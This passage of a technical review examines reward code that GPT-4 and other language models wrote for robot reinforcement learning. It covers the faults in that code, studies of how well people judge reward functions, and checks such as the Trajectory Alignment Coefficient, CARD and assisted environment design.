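Eureka's function is much easier to read, but it fits the task less well. The success test in the human-written function requires each handle to be within 0.1 of its own target. Eureka's function ignores the handles and rewards a single position for being close to both goals. If the task has two blocks, the function rewards moving only one of them. If it has one block with two handles, the centre of the block is about halfway between the goals when the task is solved, and the reward there is slightly lower than at either goal. With goals 40 centimetres apart, the two goal terms together give 0.452 at the halfway point and 0.455 at either goal.

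The difference is small and may not have affected training, and Ma and colleagues print the two functions without success rates. But the example doesn't support the idea that tidy code is easier to check against the intent. A reader who trusted the comments would reject the messy function and approve the clean one, although the messy one describes the task more accurately.

Experts can overlook such errors too. The main illustration in Ma and colleagues' paper includes a penalty for high angular velocity as an example of a component that Eureka added to improve a reward. The penalty is reversed in the same way as the one discussed earlier, so it hardly penalizes the highest speeds. The researchers apparently either didn't notice the reversal or didn't think it mattered.

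### The legs in the humanoid code

The reward functions for the running humanoid are harder to check because they take most of their information from a list of 108 numbers. A line of code might use entry 12 or 54, counting from 0, and a reader has to either trust GPT-4's comment or look up the entry in the simulator's source code. The robot-learning package Rofunc includes a copy of NVIDIA's source code for this humanoid, which shows the order of the entries.

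| Purpose according to GPT-4's comments | Entries | What the entries contain |
|---|---|---|
| Low torso | 0 | Height of the torso |
| Forward speed | 1 | Speed in the direction the torso faces |
| Upright torso, falling | 10 | How upright the torso is |
| Alternating leg movements | 12 and 13 | Positions of the first two joints |
| Using both legs equally | 12 and 13 | Positions of the first two joints |
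| Both feet off the ground | 54 and 55 | Forces on the first two joints |

The comments on height and tilt are accurate. The comment on speed is nearly accurate, but a humanoid running in circles would earn as much reward as one running straight ahead.

The source code doesn't name the 21 joints, because it loads the body from a separate file. DeepMind's *humanoid.xml* (2021) describes a similar body with 21 joints, and the first two are in the waist. NVIDIA's file may differ, but if it lists the joints in the same order, the terms for alternating legs and equal use don't involve the legs.

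The term for alternating legs has a problem even if the two entries do belong to the legs. The simulator scales each joint's position so that −1 and 1 are the ends of its range. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two positions, the term is

$$|x_1 - x_2|$$

This term measures how far apart the joints are at one instant, while alternation happens over time. Taken alone, it gives a higher reward for holding the joints fully apart than for alternating them. If the joints swing sinusoidally in opposite directions between $-A$ and $A$, the term averages $4A/\pi$, or about $1.27A$. If the humanoid instead holds one joint at $A$ and the other at $-A$, it receives $2A$ at every step, which is 57% more.

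After the humanoid hopped on one foot, GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally, which subtracts

$$|x_1 + x_2 - 1|$$

When the joints swing in exact opposition, their positions always add up to zero, so the penalty stays at 1. An unequal posture can avoid most of the penalty, as the next table shows.

| First two joints | Alternating term | Equal-use term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in opposition between −0.5 and 0.5 (average) | 0.64 | −1 | −0.36 |
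| Stay at 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay at 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses the wrong entries. It counts how many of entries 54 and 55 are exactly zero, but those hold joint forces, and the foot sensors are in entries 75 to 86. The force on a moving joint is rarely exactly zero, so the penalty probably almost never applied. The line also adds up the zeros over all the humanoids that train in parallel, so if one of them did trigger the penalty, every humanoid would lose reward.

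The person giving feedback noticed the missing low-torso penalty but did not mention the faults in these three terms in any of their four comments. The video would not have made them suspicious, because the legs did alternate after the first revision, as their second comment confirms. Someone who saw a term labelled "alternating leg movements" and then watched the legs alternate would naturally conclude that the term worked. But either something else caused the alternation or the term helped only by accident, perhaps because a humanoid that moves its legs apart while being rewarded for speed tends to end up running.

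The faults did little visible harm, and most of the students in Ma and colleagues' vote preferred the resulting gait. The faults could matter more in a later revision. If someone asked for a stronger preference for alternating legs, GPT-4 might double the weight on a term that rewards standing with the legs apart.

### Odd code that trains good policies

A reader can also correctly identify a fault in the code but misjudge its effect on the policy. Ma and colleagues print a Eureka reward for turning an object with a robot hand. Its values were negatively correlated with those of the human-written reward (−0.26), but the policy trained on it did better, scoring 1.45 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1 and the sparse reward 0.

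The function compares the object's orientation with the target using quaternions, which describe an orientation with four numbers. Multiplying the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results gives a value $q$. It is 1 or −1 when the object is in the target orientation and 0 when it is half a turn away. The sign has no physical meaning, because reversing all four numbers gives the same orientation. The function treats $q$ as a distance and computes

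$$e^{-0.5\min(q,\;1-q)}$$

The table gives the value of this term at different angles from the target.

| Angle from target | Reward if $q$ is positive | Reward if $q$ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 60° | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| 120° | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When $q$ is negative, the reward correctly rises steadily as the object turns towards the target, but when $q$ is positive, the reward is as high with the object half a turn away as with it exactly aligned.

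The function also multiplies this value by a term for the distance between the fingertips and the object. That term is 0.61 when every fingertip is 5 centimetres from the object's centre and 0.41 at 9 centimetres, but jumps to 1 beyond 10 centimetres. The function separately subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is that far away. When the orientation term is 1, the total is therefore 0.41 with all the fingertips at 9 centimetres and 0.5 with all of them at 20, so moving the hand away can increase the total.

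A coding error seems the more likely explanation for this reward, although Ma and colleagues cite their negatively correlated rewards as evidence that Eureka can discover new design principles that go against human intuition. According to the comment beside the $\min$ operation, it keeps the distance between 0 and 1, but this is false when $q$ is negative. The reward may have worked because it gives useful guidance about half the time, and because the human-written reward was not very good for this task either.

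Another of their examples looks unbalanced but has no such error. In a reward for opening a cabinet, the component for the drawer is $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. At 20 centimetres this is about 55, while the components for reaching and grasping the handle can never exceed 1. This reward scored 11.98 on the same scale, and it puts nearly all its weight on what the task requires, though a careful reader might ask for a smaller weight on the drawer. A reviewer has to judge which oddities in reward code are harmful, which takes more than listing them.

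### Choosing between two reward functions

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* measured how well practitioners can judge a reward function by reading it. All 11 participants had done research in reinforcement learning, and about four in five had taken a graduate course in it. They worked with Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world for which experts in a study by Booth and colleagues had struggled to design rewards. They first read a description of the rules, took a short quiz and played the game.

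The researchers told participants that they were working with a domain expert, who had ranked 12 recorded runs from best to worst. The ranking actually came from the true score. Participants could watch all 12 runs. From each of several pairs of reward functions, they then chose the one they thought better reflected the expert's preferences. Each function again consisted of four numbers, and most came from Booth and colleagues' participants, sometimes with a change of scale.

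To decide which choice was right, the researchers trained agents on both functions with three learning algorithms and 18 combinations of settings, using ten random seeds each. The better function was the one whose agents spent more time without hunger, both during training and at the end. Testing many training set-ups avoids favouring a reward that works with only one.

Each participant made choices under three conditions, usually four choices in each. In one condition they saw only the reward functions. In another they also saw an agreement score for each function, between −1 and 1, which measures how closely its ranking of the 12 runs matches the expert's. The third condition added a plot of where the rankings differed.

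| Measure | Rewards only | With agreement score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Mean time | 661 | 334 | 393 |
| Workload, from 1 (low) to 7 (high) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Guessing would give 50% correct. With about 44 choices in total, 65% is only just distinguishable from chance, and six of the 11 participants (55%) did no better than chance. The gains in accuracy and the reductions in workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not after a correction for multiple tests. The paper doesn't state the unit of time, but it is presumably seconds, which would make the average without help about 11 minutes for four choices.

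Six participants spent longer on the task when they had the rewards without the score, and still chose worse. Three others got every choice right without help, which would be unlikely if everyone had been guessing. One of those three still wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

Most of the wrong choices had severe consequences. In 11 of the 12 pairs the researchers publish, the agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger in a 200-step episode. The functions in one of these pairs differ in only one number.

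| Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty | Mean steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 3.25 | 5 | 31.6 |
| −5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.2 |

The second function gives a reward of 1.5 per step to an agent that stays hungry beside the water. Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study made the same error of scoring each state separately. Both functions rank the four states in the same sensible order, so a reader who checks only the order can't tell them apart.

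In all 11 severe cases, the worse function gives a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one gives zero or less. A participant who rejected every function with a positive reward for that state would have got at least 11 of the 12 pairs right. Participants could see the four numbers in each function, but most apparently didn't know which one to worry about.

Adding up the rewards by hand would not have fully predicted the result either. Take the lucky round trip from earlier, with food three steps from the water. Under the second function, the agent earns

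$$3(1.5) + 9(5) + 3.25 - 3(5) + 1.5 = 39.25$$

in 17 steps, compared with 25.5 for staying at the water. An ideal agent would therefore probably go and eat when the food is this close. Food and water were this close in about two-thirds of the possible layouts, yet the trained agents hardly ate at all. They probably found the steady income from drinking early in training and rarely explored far enough to discover something better. A reader has to predict what the learning algorithm will find as well as what the reward function pays for.

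Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying the variables that matter for a task but less good at turning them into a reward. They base this on an experiment in which Eureka improved human-written rewards even when those worked badly. The Hungry-Thirsty results fit this, since the variables were obviously relevant and only the numbers were wrong. If it holds for readers too, they should find it easier to notice a missing component than a bad weight. The person who spotted the missing low-torso penalty but no fault in the leg terms is one example.

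The study is small, and its task was easier than reviewing generated code in some ways and harder in another. Four numbers in a grid world are much simpler than reward code for a robot. Participants also knew that one function in each pair was better, while someone reviewing a single function has nothing to compare it with and may not suspect a fault. The task was harder because participants had to infer the intent from someone else's ranking, whereas a reviewer usually knows what they want.

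The 93% and 95% are probably close to the best an agreement score can achieve, because the expert's ranking came from the same true score that decided which choices were correct, so it contained no mistakes. A real expert would make some mistakes. The recorded times also leave out the work of ranking the runs.

### Predicting behaviour from a table of points

People without training did much better in a simpler setting. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked 15 people recruited online to predict what an agent would do with a given reward function. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, and four or five possible actions.

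The reward function was a table of the points a robot earned for taking an action while a fact was true. In one example, the robot earned 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Participants saw a demonstration of how the points added up, then saw a new table and chose which of three videos matched it. They did the same with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end.

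Participants chose the right video for 91% of the reward tables (41 of 45) and 93% of the goals (42 of 45), where guessing would give 33%. They took about the same time on both and reported a similar workload. Most of them still considered the rewards harder to interpret, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they did.

Rani and colleagues gave another 15 people the reverse task, which was to watch a video and write a reward table or a goal that would produce the behaviour in it. Only 47% of the reward tables and 18% of the goals were correct. Many of the wrong goals included facts that were true during the video but not at the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase. In two follow-up studies with clearer videos or a simpler kind of table, about two-thirds of the rewards were correct.

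The conclusion that people read rewards almost perfectly and only have trouble writing them would be too optimistic, because the readers chose from three videos and could rule out the two that didn't fit. Someone reviewing reward code has no such list, so they have to think of the behaviour that exploits a loophole before they can check how much reward it would get.

Mismatches are hard to notice partly because a reward can be underspecified. Rani and colleagues call a reward underspecified for a target behaviour if some other behaviour is also optimal. Four of the 21 correct tables that people wrote were underspecified. A reader who compares such a table with a video of the target behaviour will correctly find that they match, but this doesn't rule out the other behaviour. The prediction task had only one correct video for each table, so it did not test whether people notice that a reward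 also allows another behaviour.

The tasks also left out the main difficulty in Hungry-Thirsty. Actions were deterministic and agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so participants never had to compare a small reward collected forever with a larger one that takes effort to reach. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary for these reasons and note that participants could easily list every relevant fact. That is seldom possible with reward code for a robot, because it adds up continuous quantities over hundreds of steps.

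### Knowing the terms without knowing the behaviour

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) gives three reasons why showing someone the complete reward function may not be enough. The function may have too many terms to think about at once. The terms may be based on quantities that mean nothing to the reader, like entry 12 in the humanoid code. Even a reader who understands every term may be unable to work out the best plan under all of them together, as in Hungry-Thirsty.

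Sanneman and Shah consider rewards that are weighted sums and divide explanations of them into two groups. Some describe the reward itself, by listing all of its terms and weights, showing only the most important ones, or combining several into a broader concept. Others describe the behaviour the reward leads to, for example by showing the best and worst trajectories, or what the agent does in situations where a wrong action would be costly. They expect the first group to work better for simple tasks and the second for complex ones. They propose an experiment to test this but report no results.

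They also propose four ways to test whether someone understands a reward function. Two ask about its terms: people describe in their own words what the robot cares about, or pick the relevant terms from a list and give them weights. The other two ask about behaviour. People choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate what they think the robot should do to earn the most. The score for a demonstration $\xi_H$ compares its reward with that of the best possible trajectory $\xi^*$:

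$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

A person can do well on a test of the reward terms and badly on a demonstration. With the second function in the Hungry-Thirsty pair above and food nine steps from the water, someone who could recite all four numbers would get full marks for knowing the terms. Asked for a demonstration, they might repeatedly send the agent to eat and then back to the water, since eating is the point of the task. Even a lucky round trip earns only 18.25 in 29 steps, while standing at the water earns 43.5. If standing there is the best the agent can do, the demonstration scores 0.42.

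A person who approves reward code because its components look sensible has passed something like the test about terms, but whether the code matches the intent depends on the behaviour it produces. Rani and colleagues tested people on the behaviour by having them choose among videos, and the practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty had to work out the behaviour to choose between functions. Neither study used reward code written by a language model or planted a fault in the code for people to find, so their percentages can't be read as detection rates for generated code.

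A direct test would give readers a written intent and a single generated function, without telling them whether the function has a fault. The test would also need sound functions that look odd, such as the cabinet reward. Otherwise, a reader who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

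## Checks that help a reader find a mismatch

To review reward code, a reader has to predict what an agent will do with it, and many practitioners can't do this reliably even when the reward consists of four numbers. Several research groups have built aids that let the reader answer an easier question instead, such as which of two recorded runs is better or whether the robot must stay out of a certain area. Nearly all the tests with people used rewards that a person wrote or an algorithm learned, so there is little evidence on how well the aids work with reward code written by a language model.

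### Comparing two rankings

The agreement score that raised practitioners' correct choices in Hungry-Thirsty from 65% to 93% is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced it. A person ranks some recorded trajectories from best to worst. A program then computes each trajectory's discounted return under the reward function and ranks the trajectories by this number. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings:

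$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ those tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The person can also compare only some of the pairs. Computing the score doesn't involve training an agent, so a reader can check new code before using it in a training run.

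The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. These numbers look sensible, since a crash costs five times as much as a safe drive earns. Now consider a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

The reward function therefore favours this policy over staying parked, although most people would rather leave the car where it is.

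| Rank | Person | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe drive | Safe drive (10) |
| 2 | Parked | 10% risk of a crash (4) |
| 3 | 10% risk of a crash | Parked (0) |
| 4 | Crash | Crash (−50) |

Four items make six pairs, and the rankings agree on five of them. There are no ties, so the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The reversed pair also suggests setting the crash penalty above 90, because only then does the risky policy's return fall below zero.

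### Faults outside the ranked set

If the person had ranked only the safe drive, the parked car and the crash, the same reward function would have scored a perfect 1. The fault shows up only when the set includes a policy that risks a crash. Correcting the reward function for one level of risk may still not be enough. With a crash penalty of 91, it ranks all four items as the person does, but a policy with a 5% risk of crashing has an expected return of 4.95, which is still higher than the return for staying parked.

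The researchers therefore recommend ranking runs that show clearly different behaviours. For Hungry-Thirsty, they took 12 runs from partly trained agents, four each with low, medium and high scores. To test whether 12 were enough, they scored 54 reward functions on small sets of runs and on a set of 1,200, then compared the resulting orders, also using Kendall's tau. The average tau was 0.83 for sets of 12 runs, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that a set of 12 runs put, on average, about 91% of the pairs of reward functions in the same order as the set of 1,200 did.

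This is encouraging for anyone who has to rank runs by eye. But Hungry-Thirsty has only 16 cells, and a robot hand can fail in many more ways, so 12 runs may not cover them. The researchers warn that the score could mislead the designer if the person's ranking doesn't reflect what that person really wants.

The score can also miss a faulty component that has little effect on the total. For example, the reversed penalties in one of Yu and colleagues' humanoid runs would rarely change the order of two runs. Muslimani and colleagues suggest scoring individual components as future work. Larger faults are easier to catch. One of Eureka's rewards could be as high for an object half a turn from its target as for one in the right orientation, and a set that included both cases could reveal this.

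### Shaping and starting positions

A check like this shouldn't penalise guidance that leaves the task unchanged. The best-known guidance of this kind is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as the negative of the distance to the goal. The reward function then adds the discounted change in potential at each step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

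Over a whole trajectory, almost all of these additions cancel, because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains. If all the trajectories start in the same state, their returns all change by the same amount, so the ranking and the score stay the same. If they start in different states, the order can change. For example, if two trajectories have returns of 5 and 4, and their starting states have potentials of 3 and 0, their returns after shaping are 2 and 4. The researchers therefore used a fixed layout and starting position when they recorded the 12 runs.

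The proof assumes that trajectories never end. If a recording stops after 200 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, about 13% of the last state's potential remains in the total. This could reverse the order of two runs with similar returns.

Much of the guidance in generated code isn't potential-based. The term $e^{-10d}$ in the cube example rewards the agent at every step for keeping its hand near the cube. Potential-based shaping would reward it for moving closer and subtract that reward when it moved away. A term like $e^{-10d}$ can change which behaviour gets the most reward, so if it lowers the score, the reader should take the warning seriously.

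### Tuning a lander with the score

In January 2026, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score also helps people set reward weights, in the Lunar Lander study where 11 practitioners tuned eight weights. One of the researchers acted as the expert, watching 148 pairs of clips and choosing the better clip in each pair without seeing any numbers. Participants could watch 15 of these pairs.

After every change, all participants saw the new return of both clips in each pair, so even those without the score could work out which pairs were in the wrong order. The six who also saw the score rated their workload at 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 for the others. Their agents also landed on the pad more often. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in landings only barely so (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test). In the individual results, the score and the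 landings were only loosely related.

| Participant saw the score | Score of the final weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.24 | 0% |
| No | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 0.61 | 0% |
| No | 0.64 | 99% |
| No | 0.68 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% |

A reward function that scored 0.61 led to no landings on the pad, while one that scored 0.62 led only to landings on the pad. A third, which scored 0.73, gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It agreed fairly well with the expert, but it gave the agent no guidance on how to land and didn't require the landing to be on the pad.

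The formula also gives sparse rewards relatively high scores, because a tie lowers the score less than a reversed pair does. A reward function that orders half of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest scores $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, while one that gets 85% of the pairs right and 15% wrong scores 0.70.

One participant in each group mistakenly gave the distance to the pad a positive weight, which rewards the lander for moving away. Their reward functions scored 0.41 and 0.42, and neither agent ever landed on the pad. The participant who could see the score knew that something was wrong but still submitted the weights after 16 changes. A low score doesn't show which weight is wrong, so someone still has to read the reward function to find it.

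The researchers also had an algorithm choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of the score on the expert's choices. Agents trained with those weights landed on the pad 70% of the time. With this method, a person only has to compare clips, as long as the list of reward components is already adequate.

Neither study of practitioners used reward code from a language model. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) applied the coefficient to reward models learned from human feedback, but compared them with the environment's own reward, not with a person's ranking. Five methods scored between −0.01 and 0.88 on three tasks.

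### A similar check on GPT-4's code

The closest test on generated code is in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper's system, CARD, uses recorded runs that the simulator has marked as successes or failures. When GPT-4 revises the reward code, CARD checks whether the successful runs earn more reward per step than the failed ones. If they do so often enough to meet the researchers' 80% threshold, CARD trains a policy. Otherwise, it skips training and sends GPT-4 a report of how often the successful runs earned more, with details of two of the runs.

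On a task where a robot arm had to unlock a door, GPT-4's first revision of the reward function made no difference. After feedback from CARD that successful runs should get more reward than failed ones, GPT-4 added a large bonus for completing the task, and the success rate rose significantly. Leaving out this kind of feedback lowered performance in a test on three tasks.

CARD compares average reward per step because successful runs often end early, which gives them less time to collect reward. But training maximises the total. Suppose a successful run earns 1 per step and ends after 50 steps, while a failed run earns 0.5 per step for 200 steps. The successful run has the higher average, so the code passes the check. Without discounting, however, the agent earns 100 for failing and 50 for succeeding. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would detect this mismatch because it compares totals.

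CARD requires someone to define success in a way the simulator can test, but it doesn't require anyone to rank runs. Defining success this way is difficult for goals such as a natural gait. A person could rank the runs instead, which would amount to using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on generated code, but Sun and colleagues did not try this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also relies on automatic checks, using training diagnostics to flag common faults in generated rewards.

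### Environments that expose a bad reward

All these checks depend on which runs someone has recorded, and a rare fault is easy to miss in a handful of videos. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer sets reward weights that work in the environments seen so far, and software then proposes a new environment. The designer watches what the robot does there and revises the weights, and the process repeats.

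The system treats the designer's weights $\tilde w$ as a clue to the true weights $w^*$, which nobody knows. It assumes that designers usually choose weights that work well in the environments they have tested, $M_1, \dots, M_n$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w, M_i})\right)$$

Here $\xi_{\tilde w, M_i}$ is the best trajectory in environment $M_i$ according to the designer's weights, and $R_{w^*}$ is its return under the true weights. A larger $\beta$ models the designer as more skilled. Many sets of weights usually remain plausible because they lead to similar behaviour in every environment tested so far. The system keeps 500 such sets, samples 64 new environments, and proposes the one where the designer's response is expected to rule out the most alternatives.

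He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. Its reward had six components, such as speed and distance from other cars. The current reward function tended to fail in the environments the system proposed, even though the system did not search for failures. One was a rather empty road where the car crashed. A designer looking for difficult traffic might never have tried that road.

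Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards for this task. They had ten minutes to learn the components, then did four rounds with each of three ways of choosing environments: the system's proposals, the most crowded roads and random roads. Because the study had no true reward function for comparison, the researchers counted seven kinds of violation in new environments, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the system's proposals led to the fewest violations on average.

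Some of the behaviour that the experts rated worst, including several near-collisions, broke none of the seven rules. Automatic rules would have missed these cases, but a person who saw the right situation could recognise the problem. The sample was small, and experts may be better than other users at turning what they see into new weights.

The experts had to supply revised weights in every round, and the system also needs a simulator and a realistic range of environments. Each proposal required 32,000 trajectories (500 sets of weights in 64 environments) but took only about four minutes because the planner was fast. With reinforcement learning, each proposal would require at least 500 training runs, one per set of weights, which is more than the 400 policies in Eureka's entire search. He and Dragan leave this problem open.

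They did not test rewards written by a language model, which can also have faults that changing the weights won't fix. For example, GPT-4's term for alternating legs does not measure alternation, whatever its weight. The designer can add components during the process, but has to notice that one is needed.

### Asking what the user expected

A reward function can also be wrong because its writer misunderstands the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user confuses the switches and rewards the agent for pressing the wrong one. As long as the reward depends on which switch the agent presses, any reward function that looks right to the user will lead to the unsafe state.

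Their method therefore tries to work out what the user expected to happen. It needs a model of how the user believes the environment works, and it assumes that the user expects the agent to behave optimally in that model. Let $x^\pi(s)$ be the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$. The method makes two lists:

- possible goals, where $x^\pi(s) > 0$ for every optimal policy
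- possible forbidden states, where $x^\pi(s) = 0$ for every optimal policy.

Both lists can include states that the user doesn't care about. The method then looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possible forbidden state in the real environment. If it can't find one, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, for example "do I need to avoid s?" It updates the lists after each answer and tries again.

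Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five types of grid world, including one where the robot could use a moving walkway that the user didn't know about. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and was highest on a walkway grid of 121 cells. The resulting policies never violated the user's expectations. Policies from a simplified version of an older method, which asks no questions, violated between about one and six expectations on average.

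However, no people took part. The computer looked up the correct answer to every question. A person can easily say whether a robot should avoid a certain grid cell, but would find it much harder to answer the same question about a list of joint positions and velocities.

The method also assumes that the user can work out what the reward function leads to. One expert in Booth and colleagues' study knew the rules of Hungry-Thirsty but wrote a reward function whose best policy was to drink forever. In a case like this, the user's model matches the real environment, so the optimal policy already satisfies both lists. The user would get no questions from the main method, and the error would go unnoticed. The method would even treat being free of hunger as something the user might want to avoid. Mechergui and Sreedharan also describe an extension for users whose predictions are noisy.

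If a language model writes the reward code and misreads the user's instruction, the method would treat that misreading as what the user expects. Mechergui and Sreedharan also do not address bugs in reward code, and they did not test rewards written by a language model.

### Naming what the robot is unsure about

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compares a targeted question with a demonstration of the robot's behaviour. Twelve people showed a real robot arm how to carry a mug. They knew it should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. The robot learned a reward from their demonstrations and from some earlier ones that had neglected one of these requirements.

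Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, and after being told which requirement the robot was unsure about. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best trajectories.

| Guidance | Average change |
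|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Naming the requirement | +0.021 |

The differences are small. Watching the robot helped no more than having no guidance, even though participants knew all four requirements. After naming a requirement, the robot also gave it more weight when learning from the new demonstrations, so the improvement came from the explanation and the weighting together. In this study, the robot always named the right requirement because the researchers had chosen it in advance.

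In practice, the robot would have to find the neglected requirement itself. Merker and colleagues have it check how much each quantity varies between demonstrations. If people always keep the mug upright but pass the laptop at very different distances, the robot asks about the laptop. A language model only helps to select the relevant quantities. The method needs several demonstrations from the person, so it can't be applied directly to reward code written from a single sentence.

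## How much human effort the loop saves

Nobody seems to have compared how long people take to write a reward function by hand with how long they take to correct a language model's code for the same task. Most published savings are measured in other units, such as comparisons, rounds or lines of code, and few cover all the work people put in.

### Four kinds of work

Before the first round, someone has to build or adapt a simulator, describe its variables to the language model and often supply example rewards or a fitness function. In each round, people watch policies and choose between them or comment on them. They can do other work while policies train, but the waiting makes the project take longer, and they have to return to it after every round. At the end, someone should check the final policy in more situations than people saw during the loop.

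The table shows what six studies report about each kind of work.

| Study | Setup | Judging | Waiting | Final checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Not timed | Two comments, not timed | 0.5–10 hours per policy | 100 videos per movement task, not timed |
| Yu and colleagues | Not timed | 49 queries, not timed | Several hours per round | 20 votes on one pair of videos |
| Hazra and colleagues | Not timed | 1,400 comparisons, not timed | 24 or 50 hours per round | Votes by new evaluators, not timed |
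| *Text2Touch* | Not timed | None (automatic score) | Given in training steps | Trials on a real robot hand, not timed |
| Liang and colleagues | Not timed | 56 seconds per turn (median) | Almost none | User marks success |
| Ratner and colleagues | Not timed | Timed, with the design work | Almost none | Computed in new environments |

Only Liang et al. and Ratner et al. recorded how long people worked. Both used a planner instead of reinforcement learning, so their participants hardly had to wait.

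### Setup that the round counts leave out

Xie and colleagues report that fewer than three rounds of human feedback raised the success rate on Stack Cube from zero to almost 100%. Before the first round, however, an expert had described the environment as a set of Python classes, and the prompt listed functions for calculating distances and rotations. For the drafts that improved this much, the prompt also included an example written by an expert.

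The training settings required expert work too. Xie and colleagues chose the settings that worked best with the human-written reward function, then used the same settings for GPT-4's code. A new task has no human-written reward function, so someone would have to find good settings another way.

Other researchers acknowledge some of this human effort. Cardenoso and Caarls count the hand-written fitness function in systems like Eureka as human effort, and their own system removes it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop for training racing agents in a video game. The researchers gave the language model a list of the game's variables instead of its source code, and they note in a footnote that naming and commenting these variables properly took effort.

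*ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system in which people do much of the judging during setup. In one example, a coding agent had to write a reward function that detects from camera images whether a robot has fastened a zip tie. People recorded a few minutes of footage showing successes and failures, labelled it, and stated how accurate and fast the detector had to be. The agent then tested its versions of the detector against the labelled footage, which it could not train on. Labelling the footage and writing the requirements took additional time beyond the few minutes of recording.

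### Setup and checking in Text2Touch

*Text2Touch* required a lot of human setup before a language model could write a working reward function for its robot hand. It started with Eureka's prompt, which had worked in environments with about ten variables. The robot hand's environment had more than 70, and none of the five language models it tested solved the task with that prompt.

The researchers changed the prompt to list every variable with its type and to let the model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for ending a run early. With both changes, the share of successful attempts ranged from 10% to 84%, depending on the language model. The researchers also rewrote the task description, because simple versions were unclear and very detailed ones introduced human biases. Their comparison of prompts and models involved 2,000 reward functions.

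The rest of the training process, including a human-designed series of subgoals, came from an earlier project that used a human-written reward function. This makes the comparison between the two kinds of reward fair, but it also means that the new rewards relied on the earlier team's work.

On the real hand, the policy trained with the human-written reward averaged 0.99 full rotations per trial. The best of the three policies trained with rewards written by language models averaged 1.37. The paper concludes that such rewards can "significantly reduce the time" needed to develop new skills, but it doesn't report how long either kind of reward took to design.

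Final checking still took a lot of work. Each of the four policies needed at least 60 trials to cover ten objects, three axes of rotation and two hand positions, and someone had to put the object back whenever the hand dropped it. The researchers tested fewer hand positions than the earlier project so they could compare more policies. A language model can produce candidates faster than people can test them on a real robot, so final checking may limit how much time the loop saves.

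Checking in simulation also takes considerable time. Xie and colleagues watched 100 rollouts for each of six movement tasks and had to agree on whether each one succeeded. At 30 seconds per video, this would take five hours, far longer than writing two comments.

### A budget for REvolve and ICPL

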